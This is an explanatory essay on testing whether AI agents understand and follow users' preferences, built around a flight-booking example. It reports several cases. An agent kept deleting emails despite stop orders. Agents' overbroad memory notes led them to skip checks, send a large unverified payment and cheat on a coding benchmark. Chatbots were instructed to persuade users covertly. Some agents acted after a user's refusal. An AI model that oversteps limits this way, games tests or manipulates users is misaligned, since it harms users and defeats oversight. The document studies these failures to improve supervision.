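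In another experiment, 14 students played for real money. They answered everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. In more than half of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic also provide a transcript of an interview with a student who did this all three times. He told the interviewer that he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

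Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people's preferences reverse. They controlled for 13 possible objections, including the suspicion that participants behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, training that a user booking one flight to Lisbon has not had.

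### What the agent should match

Suppose a user picks a €150 daytime flight over a €100 night flight, which suggests that rest is worth at least €50 to them. The same user is then asked what fare would make the daytime flight and the €100 night flight equally good, and says €130, which puts rest at €30. Both answers are honest, but no single value fits both. A tester who treats one answer as correct will mark an agent wrong for relying on the other.

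An agent can act on the preferences that stay the same however it words the question, and treat the rest as undecided. Suppose a user will always reject a ticket for the wrong date and will always pay €20 more to avoid a night flight, but gives answers that vary with the wording once the difference in fare exceeds €30. The agent can buy the daytime flight if it costs €20 more. If the difference is €40, it should show the user both flights, because any estimate of what the user would pay to avoid the night flight would depend on which question it asked.

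A more ambitious answer is to judge the process by which the user reached a preference. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys about the value of nature should work as architects, who help to build a defensible value, and "not as archaeologists". For the Lisbon agent, the right flight would be the one the user settles on after seeing the relevant facts and weighing fare against sleep in more than one way. This fits the working definition of understanding, which already refers to a user who knows the relevant facts. This standard is harder to test, since the correct answer doesn't exist until someone has taken the user through the process.

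### Helping users form a preference

Recent work has moved from asking users what they want to showing them examples that help them work it out. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who wants an essay in a "unique" tone but cannot say which. The user can't answer "What kind of unique tone?" but can read a draft and notice that it is too emotional.

One study trains a model with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree from vague to specific. The user can state a wish only after the model has asked about it directly or shown something related. Training rewards the model for each wish it brings out and penalises long replies. Without this training, a Llama model instructed to help users discover what they wanted mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. On a drawing task, the share of wishes it brought out, adjusted for difficulty, fell from 45.6% with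 no such instruction to 40.0%. A Qwen model given the same instruction offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. In a study with 75 people, the trained model also left users more satisfied and took them less time.

*AcCoRD* (2026) tested agents on shopping and travel bookings with simulated users who reveal some preferences only if the agent mentions the relevant feature. For example, a traveller might realise that they need a checked bag when they see a fare that includes one. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 for satisfying ordinary unstated preferences, but only 0.23 for those that the agent had to prompt by mentioning a feature. Its score for the latter was 0.65 in the travel tasks, which had only about 14 options per category. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of the tasks in either domain, and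 telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step made no consistent difference.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, provide the fullest account of what an agent has to do. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

- For a search feature, such as the fare, a question is enough, because the user already knows what they want.
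- For an experience feature, the user needs an example. They may not know how they feel about a 3 a.m. change of planes until they see one in an itinerary.
- For a credence feature, the user needs an explanation. They can't have a view on a fare that cancels the return leg if they miss the outbound flight until someone tells them that such fares exist.

The researchers first asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after receiving examples and in 75% after an explanation. These results show that people answer more readily once they have help, but not that they would give the same answer a week later or after a different explanation.

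### The CoShop results

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated users who want clothes, films or books. Each user has one target item, which a real person had bought or rated highly, and starts out aware of only a few of the preferences that identify it. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, in which a question, example or explanation can make the user aware of more preferences. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the preferences they are aware of by then, and the agent and user succeed if that item is the target.

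Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. The table shows how often each model and its user ended up with the right item after a conversation.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
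| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

No model elicited more than 54% of the users' preferences. Two of the smaller models also failed on films and books when they had the full list, because Haiku 4.5 ran out of context and GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching without stopping. The drop in performance from full information to conversation is therefore clearest for the stronger models.

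The conversations show how the models missed users' preferences. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. No model explained technical features unprompted, and the models' examples tended to repeat features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences it elicited rose from 44% to 61% and its success rate from 36% to 46%.

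Saracay and colleagues argue from this that agents should help users construct preferences instead of only asking for them. A user who has never heard of a feature can't request it or recognise the right item in a list. Simulated users who knew all their preferences and saw complete descriptions picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first. The point about recognition is the strongest part of the case for anyone checking an agent, because a Lisbon user who knows nothing about fare conditions can't catch the agent's mistake about them.

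The exact figures are less reliable. A language model decided which feature each of the agent's questions referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions probably received no credit. The researchers classified features from purchase records, which put a book's author among the features that require an explanation. CoShop also has a correct answer only because each simulated user has a fixed target. It measures how well agents uncover preferences that someone has written down in advance, and provides little evidence about users whose preferences could develop in several directions.

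### When help becomes steering

Users who have not yet formed their preferences are the easiest for an agent to lead. The agent's choice of which flights to show and which features to explain can influence what they end up wanting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who begin with no direction, but their simulation leaves out the possibility that it could push them towards something new.

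In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In their experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
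|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without a warning reported noticing any bias. They were also about as willing as the other participants to keep their book rather than trade it for a dollar. A user's satisfaction with a booking is therefore poor evidence that the agent served the preferences they would have had without its influence.

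These chatbots were instructed to sell, which an honest booking agent would not be. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's interviews unintentionally shifted people's judgments by comparing the people it interviewed with people who had only written a paragraph, and they saw no shift. This is mildly reassuring, but the interviews lasted five minutes, and because the comparison was between groups, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A developer who earns commission from an airline also has a reason to build an agent closer to the chatbots that were told to sell.

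An agent can't avoid influencing the user entirely, because even the form of the question changed the answer in the road-safety experiment. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who reached a similar conclusion about doctors asking for a patient's consent. If doctors help construct the patient's preferences, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rule for this, but some precautions follow from the experiments.

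One way to reduce the effect is to present options neutrally. In the e-book study, neutral descriptions removed most of it, while labels did not reliably reduce it. The Lisbon agent can list the same facts for every flight, in the same words, and shuffle the order. A developer can test this by showing the same flights to different users in different orders and checking whether the order changes what they choose. Even with neutral wording, the agent still has to choose which facts to include. If it adds a column for legroom, some users will start to care about legroom.

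The agent can also ask again in another form, since repeating the question in the same form may not expose a conflict. The student in the interview transcript chose the safer bet all three times but also priced the other bet higher all three times, so the contradiction appeared only between the two forms. After the user has picked the €150 daytime flight, the agent can ask what daytime fare would make the two flights equally good. If the user says €170, the answers agree and the agent can buy the ticket. If the user says €130, the agent should point out the conflict, say which answer leads to which flight, and let the user decide before it pays.

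## Checking what the agent remembers about the user

Many agents store what they learn about a user, because asking the same questions before every trip would soon annoy the user. Information stored months ago can then affect a Lisbon booking as much as the user's request does, and the user may never have seen it.

Agents carry information between sessions in three main forms. A transcript is the raw record of an earlier conversation. A note is a short text that the agent writes itself, often in a file such as MEMORY.md that its software loads at the start of every session. A profile is a set of preferences that the agent infers from activity such as past bookings, payments and messages. If there is too much saved information to load in full, a retrieval system searches it and gives the agent only the entries that seem relevant.

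A check of memory should look for three faults:

- **Too broad.** The user once asked for the cheapest airport bus, and the agent's note reads "prefers the cheapest option".
- **Out of date.** The agent has the user departing from a city they have since left.
- **Lost.** The user told the agent to ask before paying, but the agent no longer has that instruction when it reaches the payment page.

### Instructions lost in a long session

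A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent no longer sees anything the summary leaves out.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported losing emails this way in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. She sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

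Yue said that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat, whereas the contents of MEMORY.md effectively survive compaction.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. It also doesn't explain the whole incident. Yue sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she had not worked out whether she had missed one.

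*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows that compaction can cause this failure, using an experiment modelled on the incident. The agent at first obeyed an instruction not to act until told to, but the compaction summary left that instruction out and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Compaction is especially likely to drop limits on what the agent may do. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave coding agents three rules and found that about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Models with the largest context windows still scored about as well on their tasks as before,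 so a developer who measures only task completion would not notice the missing instructions.

### Notes that go beyond what the user said

After the deletions, OpenClaw wrote a rule into its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. A note like this protects an instruction from compaction, but the agent chooses the wording and may record more than the user said.

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues from Princeton University and Anthropic gave AI agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

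The researchers loaded these notes into fresh sessions and gave the agents 300 simulated tasks in which a mistake would be serious. In 200 of them, half everyday and half coding, the agent could find a reason to ask the user first by looking at the files. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but the agent could find the problem by running an optional check. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The agents also had a general instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

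Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary question or check before acting less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts with the note quoted above, and in none without it.

The users had only told the agents to stop asking questions, but the agents also skipped checks they could have run themselves. Similarly, if a user says "no need to check with me" about a bus ticket, the agent might later book the Lisbon flight without opening the organisers' email.

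A preference can have this effect too. In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" instead of waiving confirmation. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the preference to the task at hand, and Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of attempts with these notes.

The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking the user in the 100 everyday tasks where they should have asked.

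| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The most recent models were less affected. GPT-5.6, the only model in the study from another developer, also took more unsafe actions with notes than without them.

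Other kinds of memory caused similar failures. When given notes about users who had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while making legitimate repairs to outdated software tests. With those notes, Opus 4.8, a newer model, cheated on a coding benchmark 74% of the time, up from 29%.

### Errors in writing and errors in reading

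Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can overgeneralise. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the user's original instruction applies, and sc(*m*) the situations that the wording of the memory covers. The agent overgeneralises when writing the memory if sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*). It overgeneralises when reading if it acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets.

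Suppose the user typed "just get the cheapest" while buying an airport bus ticket. If the agent writes the note "prefers the cheapest option", it has overgeneralised when writing, because the note also covers flights. If it instead writes "asked for the cheapest airport bus on 3 March", which does not cover flights, and later buys the night flight because of that note, it has overgeneralised when reading. A transcript contains the user's own words, so sc(*m*) = sc(*H*), and any unwarranted action based on it is an error in reading.

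To measure errors in writing, the researchers had a language model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

Reading the notes and rewriting the broad ones may not be enough, because ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict what the agents would do. Agents took unsafe actions in 79% of attempts with notes from the three narrowest levels, compared with 86% with notes from the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but these still affected its behaviour on most kinds of task. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of attempts even with transcripts, which kept the user's original words. An agent can infer a general rule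 from a record of one occasion, and a person who reads only the record will not see that inference. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend auditing behaviour as well as text.

The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers scripted the chores and chose later tasks to which the notes should not apply. They also loaded each note automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to retrieve it from among many others.

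### Preferences inferred from activity

An agent with access to a user's past bookings can infer preferences the user has never stated. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this and whether they recognise what they cannot learn from the history. The researchers, from Ohio State University and Apple, created a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a history of 3,051 events for one invented person. They wrote 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the usual restaurant in the history, but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

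Seven agents got right 62% to 76% of the details they could infer, and 21% to 51% of the details that only the user could supply. Claude Opus 5 did best on both kinds. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks.

The agents asked for only 11% to 44% of the details they needed from the user. Between 23% and 40% of their requests were needless, because the history contained the answer, the detail was irrelevant or the agent had already asked. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to identify the gaps and ask before starting raised its success rate from 39% to 54%, but more than half of its requests were then needless.

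Giving an agent more of the user's history helped it infer preferences but did not help it notice what was still missing. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the history, the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 34% to 21%. In one failure, an agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in, without recognizing that the dates still had to be decided. An agent booking a trip to Lisbon may likewise be less likely to ask about that trip if it has years of past bookings to draw on.

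The agents also chose correctly less often on the ten tasks in which a user's recent behaviour differed from their long-term pattern than on the benchmark as a whole. For example, someone who had usually chosen window seats had lately been choosing aisle seats.

The benchmark is probably easier than working from a real user's history. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, reviewers edited the data until it supported a clear answer. A real user's past bookings may not point to one clear preference.

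### Preferences that never reach the agent

*Why Bother Me Again?*, which found that agents sometimes ignore a setting they already have, also tested whether they can learn such settings from experience. It scores whether the agent picks the right setting for matters such as how much to do without asking. It does not count repeated questions, despite its title. Four simulated users had separate preferences for work and personal life, and revealed them through their reactions over 99 sessions. Five of each user's preferences changed along the way.

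Agents without memory picked the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Agents that kept notes in a file and read the whole file each time reached 59.2%. Three systems that searched a larger store scored about 50%, so their memory gave them almost no advantage over agents without memory.

The researchers examined a sample of the information the agents had when they made their choices. The three search-based systems supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems stored the objection, but the search-based ones did not retrieve it when the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder.

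The file helped agents keep up when a user's preferences changed. They chose correctly both before and after the change in 25% of cases, compared with 11% without memory. But when a user wanted different treatment at work and at home, agents with the file did worse, getting both right 14% of the time, compared with 22% without memory. An agent that learns to save money on a user's holidays may therefore do the same for a work conference.

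### Auditing a note

These results suggest a procedure that covers what the agent wrote, what it does with the note and what it failed to keep:

1. Find the conversation or activity behind each note and compare the two.
2. Rewrite the note so that it states where it applies and when it expires.
3. Try the agent on a task outside that scope, with and without the note.
4. Look for instructions that should be in the agent's memory but are missing.

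Suppose the Lisbon agent's memory contains the note "prefers the cheapest option". The tester traces it to the user's request for an airport bus ticket, for a 20-minute ride where comfort hardly mattered. An accurate note would read, "On 3 March, the user asked for the cheapest ticket for a 20-minute bus ride. This does not cover flights. Review in September." If the user does want the cheapest option everywhere, they can confirm this, and the agent can record it as a separate instruction.

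Setting the expiry date takes judgment. A preference about money may change with a new job, while a food allergy probably won't. The agent can keep the note after that date, but it should confirm the preference with the user before relying on it.

For the third step, the tester changes the request to "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference." The tester leaves out "cheapest" because an agent that picks the lowest fare might otherwise be following the request and not the note. The tester offers a €90 night flight and a €140 daytime flight, then runs the booking several times with no note, with the original note and with the rewritten one.

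| No note | Original note | Rewritten note | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Night | Day | The note was too broad | Keep the rewritten note |
| Day | Night | Night | The agent reads too much into the note | Remove the note from flight bookings |
| Night | Night | Night | The note is not the main cause | Elicit the user's preference about rest |
| Day | Day | Day | None found in this case | Try other tasks and prices |

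The tester should then restore the word "cheapest" and see whether the agent asks about night flights before paying. The original note may make the literal reading look like a settled preference, so an agent that would otherwise have asked may go straight to payment. Another run should include the organisers' email, to see whether an agent that has the note still opens the email. A few successful runs are weak evidence, because an agent that makes no mistakes in ten runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

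In the fourth step, the tester starts from the user's past messages, because the memory file doesn't show what the agent failed to record. If the user once chose a €150 daytime flight over a €100 night flight, the tester checks that the agent recorded the choice and that the record reaches the agent during this booking. A developer can check this by reading the text the model receives just before the agent pays. That text should also contain any instruction to ask before paying, even after compaction. If it doesn't, the developer can have the software add the instruction again after every compaction, and make the payment system require confirmation in case the agent ignores the instruction.

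## Restating the task and asking the user to approve

A payment system that waits for confirmation protects the user only if the confirmation shows whether the agent has understood. Doctors and air traffic controllers have long dealt with a similar problem by having the person who receives an instruction repeat it while the person who gave it listens for mistakes.

### How people check one another's understanding

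In teach-back, a clinician explains a treatment and asks the patient to explain it back in their own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it another way and asks again. For *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues recorded doctors' visits with 74 diabetes patients who had trouble understanding health information. The doctors checked the patient's understanding of only 12% of the new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors checked had about nine times the odds of better-than-average blood sugar control. With so few patients, the true figure could be between about 1 and 75, and doctors who check may also be better at other parts of the job.

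Griffey and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial with emergency patients who had limited health literacy. Those who did teach-back understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up better than those who got the usual discharge instructions. But they did not feel they understood more, so asking them "Do you understand?" would not have revealed the improvement.

Read-back is stricter because the exact words matter. A pilot repeats the safety-critical parts of a clearance, such as the runway and the altitude, and the controller corrects any difference. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) found that fewer than 1% of controllers' messages led to a mistaken read-back. Hospital laboratories also use read-back when they telephone urgent results. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask for a read-back in 822 calls and caught 29 errors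 (3.5%).

A read-back can fail if its words fit two different actions. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM co-pilot repeated his route clearance and added that the plane was "now at take-off". The controller took this to mean the plane was waiting in position, and answered "OK". Radio interference hid the rest of his reply, which told the crew to stand by. The plane was already moving, and it hit another aircraft on the runway, killing 583 people.

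Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give a general account of such exchanges. The listener has to give evidence of having understood the speaker, and the two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. In small talk, a nod or a relevant reply is enough. People repeat the digits of a telephone number because a single wrong digit makes it useless. They don't repeat everything, because they also try to keep their combined effort low.

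### What carries over to an agent

For the Lisbon booking, the agent should put the user's wish in its own words, like a patient in teach-back, because repeating "cheapest" would not show how it interprets the word. Like a pilot in read-back, it should also state the exact date, fare and recipient of the money.

A restatement is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a patient. People find it hard to paraphrase something they have not understood, but a model can paraphrase almost any request, so its restatement may only echo the user's words. A model may also restate a preference accurately and still act on it wrongly, as with the models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them.

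The user is also less well placed than a controller to catch errors. A controller knows which clearance they gave and can compare the read-back with it, but the Lisbon user can't reliably correct the agent on the conference date or on what a night's sleep is worth. Controllers listen for errors as part of their job, while the user may be reading the agent's message on a phone between meetings.

### A weak and a strong restatement

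A weak restatement of the Lisbon task would be, "You'd like the cheapest flight to Lisbon for your conference. I'll find the best option and book it." An agent could write this whether it was going to buy the night flight or the daytime flight.

A strong restatement commits the agent to things the user can dispute. Suppose the night flight costs €90 and the daytime flight €140.

| Part | What the agent writes | What the user may notice |
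|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | "I take 'cheapest' to mean the lowest fare that lets you arrive rested." | They really do want the lowest fare |
| Assumption | "Your calendar gives the conference date as 12 May. I haven't checked this with the organisers." | Nobody has confirmed the date |
| Rejected alternative | "A night flight costs €90. I rejected it because it changes planes at 3 a.m." | They would accept the change of planes |
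| Consequence | "The daytime ticket costs €140 and is non-refundable." | They may need to cancel |
| What would change the plan | "I'd switch to the night flight if the daytime fare rose above €170." | €80 is too much or too little to pay for rest |

The last line is especially informative because it shows how the agent weighs fare against rest, which the choice of a €140 flight does not. The line about where the date came from is less reliable, because a user who is sure of the date will probably skip it.

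Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread the user. If agents write the weak restatement equally often whether or not they have understood, the chance is still 30% after the user reads it. Suppose instead that 90% of agents that understood would write the strong restatement above, but only 10% of those that misread would. Reading the strong restatement then lowers the chance of a misreading to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 4.5%. These remaining cases are false passes, in which an agent passes the check despite having misunderstood. For the non-refundable ticket, 4.5% is still above the 2.5% break-even point for a €5 check, so another check would be worthwhile if it could catch the remaining mistakes.

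### Binding the approval to one action

An accurate restatement doesn't help if the agent then does something else. "Book the flight we discussed" could refer to several flights, so a user who approves it hasn't agreed to a particular one. An approval request should show the recipient, the amount and the effect: "Pay the airline €140 from the card ending 4821 for one seat to Lisbon on 11 May, landing at 15:40. The ticket is non-refundable."

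Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes a design in which the approved statement maps to a single action. The design comes from a system Wu led at Apple for asking questions of a company database. A language model could help the user formulate a question, but the user had to read and confirm the exact question. Ordinary software with fixed rules then turned it into a database query, and the same question always produced the same query. Wu extends the principle to agents by letting a model influence which action it proposes but not which action the system executes.

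For the Lisbon payment, this could work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a purchase by filling in fixed fields for the flight, passenger, date, fare, card and refund terms.
2. Ordinary software checks the fields against the airline's offer and writes the approval request from them. The model doesn't write this text, so it can't describe one purchase and submit another.
3. The user approves or refuses.
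4. The payment system executes the stored fields once. If the fare or any other field has changed, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

This makes the system less flexible, because it has to decline any request that the fields can't express. Wu publishes no performance figures for the database system. The design guarantees that the user gets what they approved, but not that they read it or that the date was right.

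Developers also need to test whether the system follows the user's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) opens with two failures in critical systems. In one, an officer approves the cancellation of two military strikes, but the agent cancels only one and then asks for approval again. In the other, a spacecraft operator selects "Reject" and the software submits the command anyway. The paper tested for such failures in 3,300 approval episodes, using retail tools and other publicly accessible systems because defence and aerospace records are rarely public. It treats stopping refused work and completing approved work as separate obligations. A tester of the Lisbon agent should likewise check that it buys nothing after a refusal and buys both tickets when the user approves a return trip.

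A refusal can also be ambiguous. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task called for. Agents also tend to look for another way to do the task after a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. If the Lisbon user refuses a €90 night flight, the agent should ask why before it proposes a €95 one.

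### Approving steps and approving plans

An agent can ask for approval before each step or once for a whole plan. A request about one step can show exact details, but it doesn't show how the step fits into the task. "Search for flights on 11 May?" looks harmless even if the conference has moved. If the agent presents the whole plan, the user might notice that no step opens the organisers' email.

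Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Claude shows its whole plan, and the user can edit or approve it before Claude acts. Some developers write the plan with the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this co-planning and describes its purpose as establishing common ground, much as speakers do in Clark and Brennan's account.

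*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later tool call. The step "buy the daytime flight" may be right, but the agent may still enter the wrong passenger name when it books. The plan may also leave a choice open. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent reviews a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out and asks the user about any unresolved consequential choice before starting work that depends on the answer.

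The Lisbon agent can combine the two kinds of approval. It searches for fares, shows the user its plan using the strong restatement, and later asks the user to approve the exact payment. The user gets two approval requests instead of one for every search.

### When a plausible plan wins trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest left everything to the agent.

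In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions into one step. Because the agent could perform only one action per step, it missed one transaction, and the unedited plan never produced the right result. Yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

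The table shows how often the agent produced the right result.

| Task | Agent alone | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight (correct plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

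Editing fixed a few currency exchanges but introduced errors into some alarm plans that had been correct. Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request even though its plan was correct. The differences in the averages are small enough to be due to chance. Participants who got involved found the work more demanding and were less confident in the outcome.

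Errors in carrying out plans support a separate approval for payment. The agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a plan with the top quality rating. In about half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but entered a wrong detail.

The evidence of misplaced trust is less clear than He and colleagues suggest. They count anyone who trusted an imperfect plan as having misjudged it, including the plan for repaying a credit card. On its own, the agent got the right result with that plan 78% of the time, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency plan is a better example because it always failed, though partly because of the experiment's rule about one action per step. The success rates are also out of date because GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, although current models can still write a convincing plan with a mistake in it.

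### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use, drawing on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could analyse only individual tool calls from its API, which other firms use to run Claude in their own products.

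New users let Claude Code work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that some users may just be changing Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval, to suit themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections.

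Claude also stopped to ask the user for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It asked more often than users interrupted, and the gap grew with complexity. The table gives the most common reasons why Claude stopped and why users interrupted it, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
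|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
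| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, therefore, the user supplied something that Claude had lacked or got wrong and had not asked about. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

People also gave the agent more autonomy over time. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

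On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

These figures cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. In validation, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. It also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Long tasks with many calls counted for more than short ones.

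Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action. This makes sense for code, which a developer can test and usually restore. But interrupting an agent after it has paid for a non-refundable ticket is too late, so the user still needs to approve the payment.

### Whether users read the prompts

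Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, the company planted one among the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. Only 143, or 13.6%, caught it, according to the software vendor Hyrax. The rate was roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

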